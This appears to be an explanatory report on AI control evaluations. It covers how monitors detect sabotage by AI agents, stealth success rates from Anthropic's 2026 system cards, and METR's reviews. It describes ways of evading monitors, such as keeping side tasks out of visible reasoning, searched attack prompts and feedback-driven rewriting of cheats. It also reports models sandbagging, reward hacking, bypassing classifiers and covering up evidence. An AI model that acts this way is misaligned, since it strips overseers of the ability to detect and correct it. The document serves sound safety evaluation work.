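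By August, Anthropic was using the likelihood of repeated attacks as the first step in a longer argument, set out in *making sense of the misalignment risk model*. The argument is that a model that causes harm will probably try several times, many of the attempts will happen where monitors are running, the company will probably detect at least one, and it will then probably prevent the catastrophe. If each of these four steps is 90% likely given the ones before, the conclusion is 66% likely.

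The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, particularly doubts the detection step, because Anthropic already sees and tolerates some misbehaviour from its models, and an attack might look no different. In the invented company, an engineer used to the agent's careless shortcuts could see a deliberate login flaw and dismiss it as another shortcut. The engineer would probably dismiss the next flaw for the same reason, so the agent could attack several times without making detection much more likely.

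## Results that developers have published

Developers publish dozens of percentages from these tests, and two that look alike may measure different things. One may be the share of completed attacks that a monitor flagged, and the other the share of all attempts that got past it. Anthropic published both kinds in 2026, along with how often monitors flagged its own staff's ordinary work.

### Anthropic's internal monitors in April 2026

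In April, Anthropic used two monitors, both built on Claude Opus 4.6, to check its staff's use of Claude Mythos Preview. The first read completions, the text a model produces in one turn, including its reasoning. The second also read the prompt, which for an agent contains the session so far. Anthropic ran the second monitor on everything the first flagged and on a quarter of the actions that agents took through the company's most common tools. Most sessions contain many actions. If the sampling is independent, the second monitor has about a 94% chance of reading at least one action in a session of ten (1 − 0.75^10).

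These are the results for the first monitor:

| What the monitor read | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Conversations with misaligned model organisms | 3 of 3 |
| SHADE-Arena runs selected for stealth | 96% |
| SHADE-Arena runs with direct mentions of the side goal removed | 97% |
| Synthetic samples of reasoning, one completion each | 72% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 1.2% |

Researchers had trained the three model organisms, all versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, to undermine Anthropic but had not trained them to hide it, which makes them fairly easy to catch. Catching all three is also consistent with a true detection rate as low as 29%.

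Prompted attackers often reveal themselves by mentioning a side task. This monitor did just as well when researchers removed those mentions, which makes the 97% more reassuring than it looks.

The 72% figure comes from a helpful-only model that Anthropic told to play a misaligned character. It is lower than the others partly because each sample was a single completion, whereas a conversation gives the monitor many chances to catch an attack. If its misses were independent, a monitor that catches 72% of completions would catch about 98% of attacks spread over three completions. Anthropic also found that the monitor sometimes missed cases where the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it.

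The 1.2% includes some real misbehaviour, so it isn't exactly a false positive rate. Anthropic also doesn't say what it is a percentage of. If it is 1.2% of completions, and false alarms are independent, the monitor would flag about 45% of honest sessions with 50 completions. False alarms probably cluster in a few odd sessions, so the real share would be lower, but readers still can't compare the 1.2% with the 96% as if both were shares of conversations.

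While staff were already using Mythos Preview, Anthropic upgraded the second monitor so that it reasoned before giving its verdict.

| What the monitor read | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| Side tasks that Mythos Preview completed in Minimal-LinuxBench (69) | 70% | 93% |
| SHADE-Arena attempts, agent reasoning first | 94% | 97% |
| SHADE-Arena attempts, agent not reasoning first | 89% | 94% |
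| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| MonitorBench Hard, a fixed set of 20 transcripts, three runs each | 90% | 87% |
| Transcripts that staff made in a red-team exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

On Minimal-LinuxBench, the setting that Anthropic adapted from Redwood Research's, the old version flagged about 48 of the 69 completed side tasks and the new one flagged about 64. The 95% ranges are 58% to 79% for the old version and 84% to 97% for the new one, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The drop on MonitorBench Hard, by contrast, was two verdicts out of 60.

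But the new version also flagged ordinary traffic more than three times as often. The old version might have had a higher detection rate too if Anthropic had let it flag more. Anthropic would have to compare the two versions at the same flag rate to find out how much the reasoning contributed.

A tester from METR also attacked this monitor with ten medium-effort strategies. Five of them largely failed against the old version, and Anthropic scored the new version at 7.5 out of ten. The comparison favours the new version because the tester had mostly practised against the old one, and attacks developed against one monitor often work less well on another. Both versions caught about 0% of attacks that used the tester's best strategy.

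Flags from the second monitor then went through the filtering stage, which surfaced four of five planted transcripts. Anthropic ran no similar test on the filter for the first monitor's flags. When staff used Mythos Preview, the whole pipeline surfaced several of the model's most dangerous actions and several cases of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed. Synthetic attacks can't fully reproduce real incidents like these, but the incidents don't give a detection rate.

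### Claude Opus 5 in July

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic published one for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July that includes stealth success rates from two settings.

On SHADE-Arena, which by then had 24 tasks, the rate was roughly 4–5% when the monitor could read the agent's reasoning. The scoring was a little looser than SHADE-Arena's original because an attempt could count even if the agent didn't finish the main task.

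Anthropic calculated the stealth rate for each task and averaged the 24 results, so a task with few attempts counts as much as one with many. A model that succeeded every time on one task and never on the other 23 would score 4.2%. The actual results were similar, since Anthropic notes that the successes were concentrated in a small number of tasks. Opus 5's chance of getting away with an attack was therefore probably close to zero on most tasks and much higher on a few, rather than one in 20 on every task.

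On LinuxArena, the rate was under 1%. The agent worked in realistic software environments, which Anthropic considers closer to its own deployment. A monitor built on Opus 4.6 read the full transcript, and the rate was under 1% both with and without reasoning by the monitor. Opus 5 completed the side tasks more often than recent Opus models had, but the monitor caught nearly all of those attempts. The low rate is therefore mostly due to the monitor rather than to the agent being unable to do the tasks.

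The two settings differ in their tasks, software and suspicion scoring. Anthropic didn't vary these one at a time, so the published figures don't show which difference made Opus 5 less stealthy on LinuxArena.

Mythos Preview scored well above Opus 5 in both settings. Skill at the side tasks explains only part of the gap, because Opus 5 was more skilled at them than earlier Opus models but gained little from it. The content of the reasoning seems to matter more. Other models usually mentioned the side task in their reasoning, which the monitor could read, but Mythos Preview seldom did.

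A later measurement supports this explanation. Anthropic gave its models difficult exam questions and told them to follow simple instructions about their reasoning, such as not using a certain word. Claude Mythos 5.1 followed these instructions better than any earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview. These two models also had the highest stealth rates on SHADE-Arena when their reasoning was visible. Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 is harder to monitor. That seems about right, because avoiding a word while answering an exam question is very different from hiding a plan over a day's work.

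The same system card contains other low rates that a reader could mistake for stealth rates. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, Anthropic's monitoring caught Opus 5 trying to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions or, in rarer cases, to access a service illegitimately. AISI gave the model transcripts in which it had already begun to compromise safety research, and it actively continued doing so in two of 1,482 samples. Both figures describe the model's behaviour and don't show whether a monitor would catch an attack.

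### A better attacker in September

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, has much higher stealth rates because the company had changed both the monitor and the attack prompts. The monitor was now Claude Opus 4.8, with the instructions that Anthropic uses to monitor its own staff's agents. An automated search looked for the attack prompts that produced the highest stealth rates. Anthropic then ran every model with every prompt, including the standard one, and reported each model's best result.

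On SHADE-Arena, Mythos 5.1 had a stealth rate of 16–17% when the monitor could see its reasoning and about 25% when the reasoning was hidden. On LinuxArena, where the monitor always saw any reasoning, the rate was 13% with extended thinking (a longer stretch of reasoning before the model acts) and 22% without it. The LinuxArena rates were the highest of any model Anthropic had released.

Anthropic attributes much of this to the search for better prompts. The search markedly raised the stealth rate of every model in the LinuxArena comparison except Claude Sonnet 5, which stayed near zero. Of the rates that rose, Opus 4.8's rose least. Like AISI's study, Anthropic's figures suggest that a stealth rate under 1% with a standard prompt may reflect the prompt more than the monitor.

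The same model can score very differently on different versions of a test. In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored about 4–5% on SHADE-Arena with its reasoning visible. In September, against a newer monitor, it matched Mythos 5.1 at 16–17%. Comparing Mythos Preview's April score with Mythos 5.1's September score would wrongly suggest that the new model was three or four times as stealthy.

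The September figures also allow a rough estimate of how often the monitor missed successful attacks. In its stealthiest LinuxArena condition, Mythos 5.1 completed the side task in about half of its attempts. If 22% of all attempts were both complete and unflagged, the monitor missed roughly 44% of the completed ones. In April, the upgraded monitor missed 7% of the side tasks that Mythos Preview completed in Minimal-LinuxBench. The 44% estimate is crude because Anthropic rounded both numbers and averaged them over tasks, but it is a reason for caution about relying on April's 93% detection rate. Anthropic correctly says that a large majority of attempts still failed to complete the side task undetected, but about half of all attempts failed because the agent never completed the side task.

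Reporting the best of several prompts biases the result upward, which is the safer error in a control evaluation. The results still aren't an upper bound, because Anthropic searched for better prompts but didn't train the model to attack.

The September system card reports that Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to grade bad behaviour clearly more leniently when researchers told it that a Claude model was responsible. The difference was only 0.1 points on a ten-point scale, and Opus 4.8, the monitor in these tests, didn't clearly show it. This leniency would matter mainly if Anthropic built its next monitor from Mythos 5.1 and many attacks scored close to the threshold.

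Anthropic also repeated its test of whether a model can take a chosen action 1% of the time. When Mythos 5.1 had to find its own method, it never took the action in 4,000 samples, and neither did any other model tested in those settings. When Anthropic gave it a method or a source of randomness, it took the action less than 1% of the time. Anthropic finds this only partly reassuring, because a model that acts below its target rate is also harder to catch in a test of fixed size.

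### Risk reports and newer models

In August, between the two system cards, Anthropic published a Risk Report covering all its models. It raised the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason. The September system card gives the same reason, so the new rating isn't based on the higher stealth rates.

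*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists, identifies some gaps in Anthropic's asynchronous monitoring, which didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic extended the monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It also began building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Coverage has improved since April, but without a figure for "most", readers can't calculate an overall detection rate.

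The commentary also mentions an eleven-month gap in a classifier's coverage. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and it led the company to downgrade its past assessment of chemical and biological risk. That classifier guards against misuse by people, so the gap isn't direct evidence about sabotage by agents. But a monitor can have a similar gap, and a detection rate measured in a test wouldn't reflect it, because the monitor is always switched on during the test.

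A company's latest system card may not cover its strongest internal model. Anthropic publishes a system card when it releases a model, but Axios reports that in August the company had an internal model, Model 2, that appeared to be more powerful than its best Mythos model and that it didn't plan to release. The August Risk Report covers Model 2, so it is useful alongside the system cards for judging how well the internal monitors would work against the company's own agents.

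Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September, and Anthropic kept its assessment of misalignment risk at "low". In tests without its extra production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Those were misuse tests, but refusals also affect stealth rates. A later model that refuses fewer side tasks can have a higher stealth rate without being better at hiding them.

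The newest pair, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. They are one underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Their system card includes a figure on evaluation awareness that should be read alongside the stealth rates of earlier models. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) reports that in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, researchers' tools indicated that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

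cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. That is a serious gap for propensity evaluations. For control evaluations, the main limit of the 43% is that it can't show whether Mythos 5.2 would hold back its best attacks.

### Comparing the figures

The OpenAI results most directly comparable to Anthropic's come from AISI's study of a former OpenAI production monitor. AISI's finding about GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks isn't comparable because it measures the model's propensity to carry out such attacks.

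| Test | Attacker | Setting | Monitor | What the figure counts | Result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Mythos Preview | Minimal-LinuxBench, about 200 task pairs | Opus 4.6, after the upgrade | Completed side tasks that the monitor flagged | 93% of 69 | A comparison with the old monitor at the same flag rate |
| Anthropic, July | Opus 5 | SHADE-Arena, 24 tasks | Reads actions and reasoning | Attempts that succeeded unflagged, averaged over tasks | 4–5% | A false positive rate, and a search for stronger prompts |
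| Anthropic, July | Opus 5 | Part of LinuxArena | Opus 4.6 | Attempts that succeeded unflagged | Under 1% | The same |
| Anthropic, September | Mythos 5.1, best of several prompts | SHADE-Arena, 24 tasks | Opus 4.8, reasoning visible | Attempts that succeeded unflagged, averaged over tasks | 16–17% | A false positive rate, and an attacker trained for the test |
| Anthropic, September | Mythos 5.1, best of several prompts | Part of LinuxArena | Opus 4.8 | Attempts that succeeded unflagged, averaged over tasks | 13% with extended thinking, 22% without | The same |
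| AISI, on an OpenAI monitor | Qwen 3.8 27B, with prompts, training or edited transcripts | 30 cloud-computing tasks | Former OpenAI production monitor on GPT-5.4 | Successful attacks that the monitor missed | 0.2–23% | An attacker as capable as a frontier model |

If the invented company wants to buy a monitor, its head of engineering can't directly compare the figures in the results column. The 93% is a detection rate, so higher is better, but lower is better in every other row. The first and last rows also exclude attempts in which the agent failed by itself, while the rows between them count those attempts as failures.

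As a share of completed attacks, Anthropic's monitor missed 7% in April and perhaps 44% in the worst condition in September, and the OpenAI monitor missed between 0.2% and 23%. Even in the same unit, these figures don't show that Anthropic's monitoring got worse over the summer or that OpenAI's was better, because the attacks also differed. In September, Anthropic had a newer attacking model and had searched for prompts that worked in that particular setting. AISI's attacker was a much smaller model than Mythos 5.1, though AISI could train it. Any of these differences could explain the gap even if the monitors were equally good.

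The flag threshold can change the order too, and none of Anthropic's stealth rates comes with a false positive rate measured on similar work.

Ranking developers by their results would also favor those that put the least effort into their attackers. Anthropic's September results look far worse than its July results but are much more useful, because they come from a harder test.

An engineer choosing between monitors needs results from running them on the same transcripts, with thresholds set to flag the same share of the same honest work. Anthropic's April results come close to this for two versions of one monitor, but their flag rates differed. The September results compare the attacking models instead. Every model faced the same monitor with the same set of prompts, and the results suggest that Mythos 5.1 was stealthier than Sonnet 5, at least on those tasks.

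## What a result shows about risk, and what it does not

Suppose the invented company improves its monitor and tests it again, and this time the monitor catches 95% of the attacks. The managers want to conclude that the risk of using the agent is low. To get there from the test result, they have to accept five premises:

1. The red team's attacker was at least as able as the deployed agent would be if it were hostile.
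2. The test setting resembled the deployment closely enough for the detection rate to carry over.
3. The monitor reads all of the agent's real work, as it read all the test transcripts.
4. When the monitor flags something, somebody acts on it in time.
5. The red team tried every important kind of harm.

If all five premises are true, an agent that attacks will probably fail. If one is false, the 95% may be accurate for the test but a poor predictor of what happens in deployment. Running more attempts reduces sampling error but doesn't correct for a false premise.

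### Checking the premises

The best support for the first premise comes from a red team that trains the deployed model itself to attack and finds that its success rate stops rising well before the team runs out of time. The premise fails if someone later finds a stronger attack. This can easily happen, since the monitor that Griffin and colleagues tested missed from under 1% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on the attack policy.

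Prompted attackers also tend to reveal themselves by mentioning the side task. In its April assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic suggested training a hidden goal into the attacker instead, but had not yet done so. Evaluators could then test the attacker on ordinary work, with no suspicious instructions in the prompt.

To support the second premise, the company needs to show that the test used the same kinds of task, tools and code as the deployment, and transcripts of similar length. Length affects detection as well as false alarms. Anthropic's monitor caught a smaller share of attacks when the transcripts were much longer. Even if the test runs on the real software, its inputs will probably still differ from those in deployment, as Martín Soto of AISI points out in *Next Steps for Control Safety Cases* (2025). Anthropic had not looked closely at whether some kinds of user input give a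 model unusually good opportunities to attack in ways its monitors would likely miss.

An average detection rate can also hide a weak spot. A monitor that catches 95% of attacks overall might catch 99% on nine-tenths of the work and only 59% on the rest. An agent that attacked only in that last tenth of the work would get past the monitor about four times in ten. Testing on the deployment's own tasks, as Olmo and colleagues propose, helps find such weak spots.

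The third premise, coverage, is the easiest to check, and it has failed in practice. thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's August Risk Report lists an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), the tester METR placed inside Anthropic found cloud jobs running outside the monitoring.

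Coverage also depends on the records a monitor reads. In October, METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' actions as security-critical, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Staff can also undermine coverage. Soto warns that some may be lazy about a safety procedure or deliberately skip it, and that a misaligned agent would notice quickly. The company could prepare for this by running the test with the monitor switched off and counting how many attacks the engineers catch alone.

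The fourth premise depends on what people do with a warning. At Anthropic in April, staff used the company's internal chat to report strange behaviour, then decided how much to investigate it. They were less likely to investigate a rare failure with no clear path to a serious incident. That is reasonable for ordinary faults, but a first act of sabotage could look exactly like one. Anthropic expected its investigations to catch blatant misalignment, but thought they might miss subtler kinds that left ambiguous evidence. A drill with planted attacks would support this premise if the invented company also recorded whether anybody stopped the release and looked for similar flaws.

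The fifth premise is the hardest to support, because a red team attempts only the harms it has thought of. Anthropic claims that its six pathways, together with others that the same safeguards would address, cover the vast majority of the relevant risk, though it doesn't believe that anyone deeply understands the range of ways a misaligned model could cause harm. A control evaluation can't test whether the pathways cover that much of the risk, so the claim rests on judgement.

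A company can have a red team look for omissions in its list of ways the AI could cause an unacceptable outcome. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes a procedure for this. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.) The red team proposes a way the AI could cause such an outcome despite the safeguards, and a judge decides whether the proposal is credible. The developer deploys the system only when the red team has no more proposals that the judge accepts, and the red team can keep making proposals after deployment. This would probably leave fewer omissions than if the blue team wrote the list alone. It still depends on the red team's imagination, so after an incident of a kind that nobody had proposed, the company should re-examine the premise that its list is complete.

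### What evaluators gain by assuming hostility

The five premises are demanding, but they don't include the assumption behind propensity evaluations that the model behaves in the test as it would in real work. In October 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* described early research in which AI systems detected they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. It noted that this makes their behaviour in deployment harder to predict.

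The problem has since become more serious. AISI tested Claude Opus 5 before its release in July 2026, and Anthropic published the findings in the model's system card. In one test, the model had to tell real deployment data from a synthetic reproduction of it. It was right in 95% of paired comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Mythos 5 scored 88% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 72%.

AISI's main propensity evaluation gave Opus 5 research work and a chance to sabotage it. In 9.8% of cases, the model mentioned without being asked that it might be in a test. AISI attributes this low rate to its more realistic test environments. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic studied an early version of Opus 5 on an expense-auditing task, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. The descriptions referred to a grader, although neither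 the prompt nor the model's output mentioned one.

Opus 5 never compromised safety research in AISI's main evaluation. The model may be well behaved, or it may have behaved well because it recognised the test. AISI says it can't be confident that the result represents the model's behaviour in deployment, which is the right conclusion to draw from a 95% score.

Control evaluations mostly escape this problem, because a model instructed to attack has no reason to hide a hostile intention. This let Olmo and colleagues use a simulated environment that didn't have to fool the model acting in it. They still checked whether the attacking model could tell simulated sessions from real ones, to look for flaws in the simulation. It did little better than chance when the simulator had access to the code and an honest transcript of the same job, and much better when the simulator had neither.

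One way evaluation awareness can still undermine a result is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview could probably tell that its side-task tests were evaluations, and it couldn't rule out that the model had held back. It doubted this mainly because scores on those tests had risen plausibly from one generation of models to the next, and a model would find it hard to fake a score that fitted the trend. However, in a separate test of research ability, Mythos Preview had several suspiciously good answers to choose from and deliberately submitted a weaker one to look less suspicious. This is only one transcript, but it shows that the model could adjust a score based on how it would look to others.

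The other is misplaced trust in the monitor. If the monitor is a recent model that can recognise tests, its good behaviour in a test is no more reliable as evidence than the agent's would be in a propensity evaluation. Using an older monitor helps, though perhaps less than hoped, since even Opus 4.7 was right in 72% of AISI's comparisons.

### What the result leaves open

Assuming hostility has a price, which is that the result can't show whether the agent would ever attack. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* expresses this as a conditional probability. An argument from control is about

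P(unacceptable outcome | the AI schemes)

or the chance of an unacceptable outcome given that the AI schemes.

The result also can't show how a more capable successor would do. On SHADE-Arena runs with long reasoning, the stealth success rate rose from roughly zero for earlier Claude models to roughly 4% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released, but still rated its risk as higher than that of earlier models because it was more capable and staff gave it more freedom. Anthropic concluded that keeping safeguards at the same standard isn't enough when models improve.

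Some of the present safety comes from agents' incompetence, and that protection will disappear as models improve. 80,000 Hours reports that METR found models able to start small rogue deployments at all four companies it studied. The tester inside Anthropic saw several weaknesses that a model could exploit, but found the models "comically bad" at key parts of the process, so they couldn't yet do meaningful damage.

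A third uncertainty is whether safeguards would hold if an agent knew their weaknesses. Anthropic wrote in April that its protections relied "to a significant extent on security by obscurity", meaning they worked partly because the model didn't know how to get round them. The company already knew of more serious weaknesses in its monitoring than any the METR tester found in three weeks. When staff asked Mythos Preview to guess the most important weaknesses, it didn't name them. Anthropic also removed details of the weaknesses from the published assessment, partly to keep them out of later models' training data.

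Anthropic has measured how much feedback helps an attacker. It took transcripts in which a model had cheated on a training task and Anthropic's training monitors reliably detected the cheating. It had Mythos Preview rewrite them to make the cheating harder to detect. With one attempt, the rewriting lowered detection rates, but never below the level at which Anthropic would have treated the cheating as a severe problem. When Mythos Preview had up to ten rounds and could see the monitor's reasoning between them, detection rates for about 40% of the cheats fell below that level.

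Anthropic considers the version with feedback unrealistically hard because Anthropic doesn't train its models against these monitors. That is fair for now, and knowing about a weakness isn't always enough to exploit it. In the METR exercise, a model also produced attacks using varying amounts of information about the tester's best strategy. Anthropic scored its monitor at 14 out of 15 against these attacks.

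Keeping the monitor secret is a fragile protection because a company can lose that secrecy suddenly and without noticing. For example, an employee might describe the monitor in a document that the agent later reads. To measure how much it depends on secrecy, the company can run the evaluation twice, once with an attacker that knows nothing about the monitor and once with an attacker that has read the monitor's instructions. If detection falls from 95% to 90%, a leak would be manageable. If it falls to 30%, the safety claim should state that the agent must not learn how the monitor works, and someone should be responsible for preventing that.

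### The model that the audit missed

A control evaluation can't measure an agent's inclination to attack, so developers also need audits and propensity evaluations. Audits and monitoring complement each other; for example, Anthropic's monitoring caught the bug-writing model that its audit missed.

Ordinary use wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because Anthropic's staff weren't using Claude in a way that would have triggered it. The model could have worked for months without doing harm, until somebody introduced a new tool or way of working. Anthropic also confirmed that its training monitors flagged the data used to create the model, so the monitors might have given an earlier warning if the problem had arisen by accident.

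The monitor's task was fairly easy, though, because the researchers didn't train the model to disguise the behaviour, which they had chosen to be hard to detect in an audit. A model that was good at hiding its intentions might get past both the audit and the monitor, so a developer shouldn't multiply the two miss rates as if they were independent.

Testing with both audits and monitors gives a developer good protection against hidden bugs, but much less against an agent that quietly does poor work, which both can miss. In an earlier exercise, Anthropic used prompts to give models ten quirks, and its automated audit found seven without human help. One of the three it missed was a tendency to passively underperform at research, which is easy to confuse with ordinary lack of ability. Anthropic also estimates that its monitors detect most kinds of misaligned behaviour at a high rate, with the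 exception of strategic sandbagging.

### Does control address the wrong risks?

The best-known objection to control research centres on poor work. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) that deliberate sabotage by the first very useful AI systems is a small part of the danger from AI.

In Wentworth's account, AI of roughly human ability comes first and can greatly speed up research. Superintelligence, which is far more capable than people, comes later and brings most of the danger. Developers hope to use the earlier AI to work out how to make the later AI safe, but Wentworth expects it to produce "slop", meaning work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Nobody can safely test a solution on a superintelligence, so the developer doesn't discover the mistake until it is too late. A monitor looking for sabotage would have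 flagged nothing, because the earlier AI never sabotaged anything.

Wentworth accepts that there may be a 2–20% chance that early AI schemes successfully, but thinks the risk from slop and similar failures is much larger. He also argues that control methods won't carry over to superintelligence, and that control researchers mostly don't expect them to.

In a comment on Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research calls the post a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but doesn't accept that control should therefore get less than about 20% of the effort in safety research. Shlegeris mainly argues that stopping early AI from escaping or massively sabotaging research would reduce the risk under a wide range of assumptions. Shlegeris also defines control more broadly than Wentworth does, including getting useful research out of a scheming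 AI. Eight months later, Wentworth answered that they had identified their disagreement but hadn't argued it out. Wentworth expects early scheming to be unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

One commenter supposes a 10% risk of disaster from early AI and, if humanity survives that, a 99% risk from superintelligence. The chance of surviving both is then 0.90 × 0.01, or 0.9%. If a billion dollars of control research halves the first risk, the chance rises to 0.95%. If the same amount spent on alignment research instead cuts the second risk from 99% to 98%, the chance rises to 1.8%. The commenter concludes that both are worth the money.

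These numbers support Wentworth more than the commenter suggests, because the alignment research adds 18 times as much to the chance of survival. But the gap depends heavily on the second risk being 99%. If it were 20%, halving it would raise the chance of survival from 72% to 81%, and halving the first risk would raise the chance to 76%. Control would then add nearly half as much as alignment, which would easily justify a fifth of the effort.

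The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle which problem is larger. Anthropic's staff have found that Mythos Preview overclaims research results and makes simple mistakes that can make a safety measure look less promising than it is. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. But in a test where researchers gave Opus 5 faulty data or faulty analysis code, it pointed out the problem every time. These results fit Wentworth's prediction that AI will do well where people can easily check the work and badly where they can't, though a few results from one developer are weak support. METR, however, concluded, according to 80,000 Hours, that models already had both the motive and the means to start small rogue deployments, which makes it harder to treat early scheming as too unlikely to matter.

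There is less disagreement about superintelligence. Shlegeris thinks control would still reduce the risk from moderately superhuman models. Another defender of control, replying to a different critic, quotes an earlier article that both defenders worked on, which states that control can't ensure safety with AI vastly more capable than people. Control works only while the most capable model is not too far ahead of the people and weaker models that watch it. Wentworth is therefore right that a good control result today is no evidence about superintelligence, but this counts against the research only if no harm from AI before superintelligence is worth preventing.

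Other commenters worry that control could make matters worse. If it prevents small disasters, people may not take the danger seriously until a model is too capable to control. This could happen, but a monitor that catches an agent attempting sabotage also produces evidence, and a documented attempt seems a better warning than a disaster. Another worry is that methods for getting useful research out of AI would speed up the race to superintelligence as much as they helped safety. Shlegeris replies that this objection would apply to almost anything that gives developers more options. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection. Some critics would support control only alongside a plan to pause the development of superintelligence.

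How much Wentworth's objection matters for a control evaluation depends on the agent's job. The invented company's agent fixes bugs, and engineers can test whether a fix works, so slop would be a nuisance rather than a hidden danger. An AI developer that uses agents for safety research faces a much more serious problem. Its monitor might catch 95% of sabotage attempts while its staff accept a wrong answer from an agent that was trying to get it right. That developer should test whether its reviewers catch honest mistakes in the research, just as it would test whether they catch sandbagging.

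## Independent review, the decision to deploy, and repeat testing

Once the invented company has its result, its managers can deploy the agent as planned, restrict what it works on, repair the safeguards and test again, or withhold the agent. They should decide which result leads to which choice before the red team starts, because by the time the result arrives, someone has usually promised a launch date, which puts pressure on them to deploy.

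### Fixing the pass mark in advance

The company claims that a working flaw will reach customers in at most 1% of attempts. Suppose the red team makes 473 attempts and gets two flaws through. The observed rate is 0.4%, well below the limit, but the 95% upper confidence limit, the highest true rate reasonably consistent with the result, is about 1.3%. The pass mark has to specify which figure counts, because otherwise people will quote the one that supports the decision they want.

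The company could adopt a rule like this:

| Flaws that get through in 473 attempts | Decision |
|---|---|
| None or one | Deploy the agent on the customer-accounts software |
| Two to four | Restrict the agent to code that has nothing to do with logging in, and plan a larger test |
| Five or more | Repair the safeguards and retest with new attacks |
| Five or more again after two repairs | Withhold the agent |

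The company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1% if there is at most one flaw, but five flaws would put even the observed rate above 1%.

A retest needs new attacks because the blue team will have built its repairs around the old ones. Each retest also gives weak safeguards another chance to pass by luck. If their true failure rate is exactly 1%, they have about a 5% chance of passing one test of this size. If the company tests them five times without lowering that rate, the chance that they pass at least once is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. The company should therefore report every round, including the failed ones.

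A restriction on the agent works only if the company enforces it, by locking the agent out of the login code rather than asking it to stay away. An AI developer that withholds a model from release may still let its own staff use it, and all six pathways that Anthropic assessed in April involve use inside the company.

Anthropic paused its internal cyber evaluations and its riskier reinforcement learning environments in the summer of 2026, after its models had attacked real systems during tests. It built classifiers to monitor both. By the end of August it had restarted the evaluations and most of the training, but some environments still needed a manual review.

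Developers rarely publish an explicit pass mark with their claims. In March 2026, METR complained that Anthropic had never given even a rough sense of how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 had dangerous hidden goals. Without that, readers can't tell whether any result could have changed the company's conclusion.

Even an explicit threshold can be disputed. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for the automation of AI research since its previous Risk Report. A developer may have good reasons to change a threshold, but it should also publish its result against the old one.

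A threshold also needs consequences. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses a complaint from the critic Nathan Calvin that version 3 of Anthropic's safety policy dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei has a point, since a limit set a year ago may turn out to measure the wrong thing. But a limit that the company can waive after seeing the result isn't really a pass mark.

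### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A company that sets the pass mark for its own test and grades the result needs an outside reviewer. METR has reviewed Anthropic's assessments of misalignment three times. The first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Bowman and colleagues describe that pilot as practice for obligations that might later arise under Anthropic's safety policy. The second review, in March 2026, covered Opus 4.6. The third, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assessed the August report.

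| | October 2025 | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR could see | Unredacted drafts, some internal data, an internal review, written answers and staff interviews | The unredacted report, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions | The internal version of the report |
| What Anthropic left out of its public report | Technical details, mostly about training | Five passages | Material including examples that bore on the quality of its monitoring |
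| METR's view of the risk | Very low | Very low but not negligible | Low, as a best guess |
| Main weakness METR found | The model might reason about simple misbehaviour without writing it down | The model might recognise the tests, and there was little evidence of the limits of its abilities | The methods might not detect a higher risk |

Some of the benefits of a review don't appear in the published version. An October 2025 version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version lists nine minor and three significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. METR also had the company complete a checklist of assumptions it expected to rely on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR published the checklist but couldn't publish the answers.

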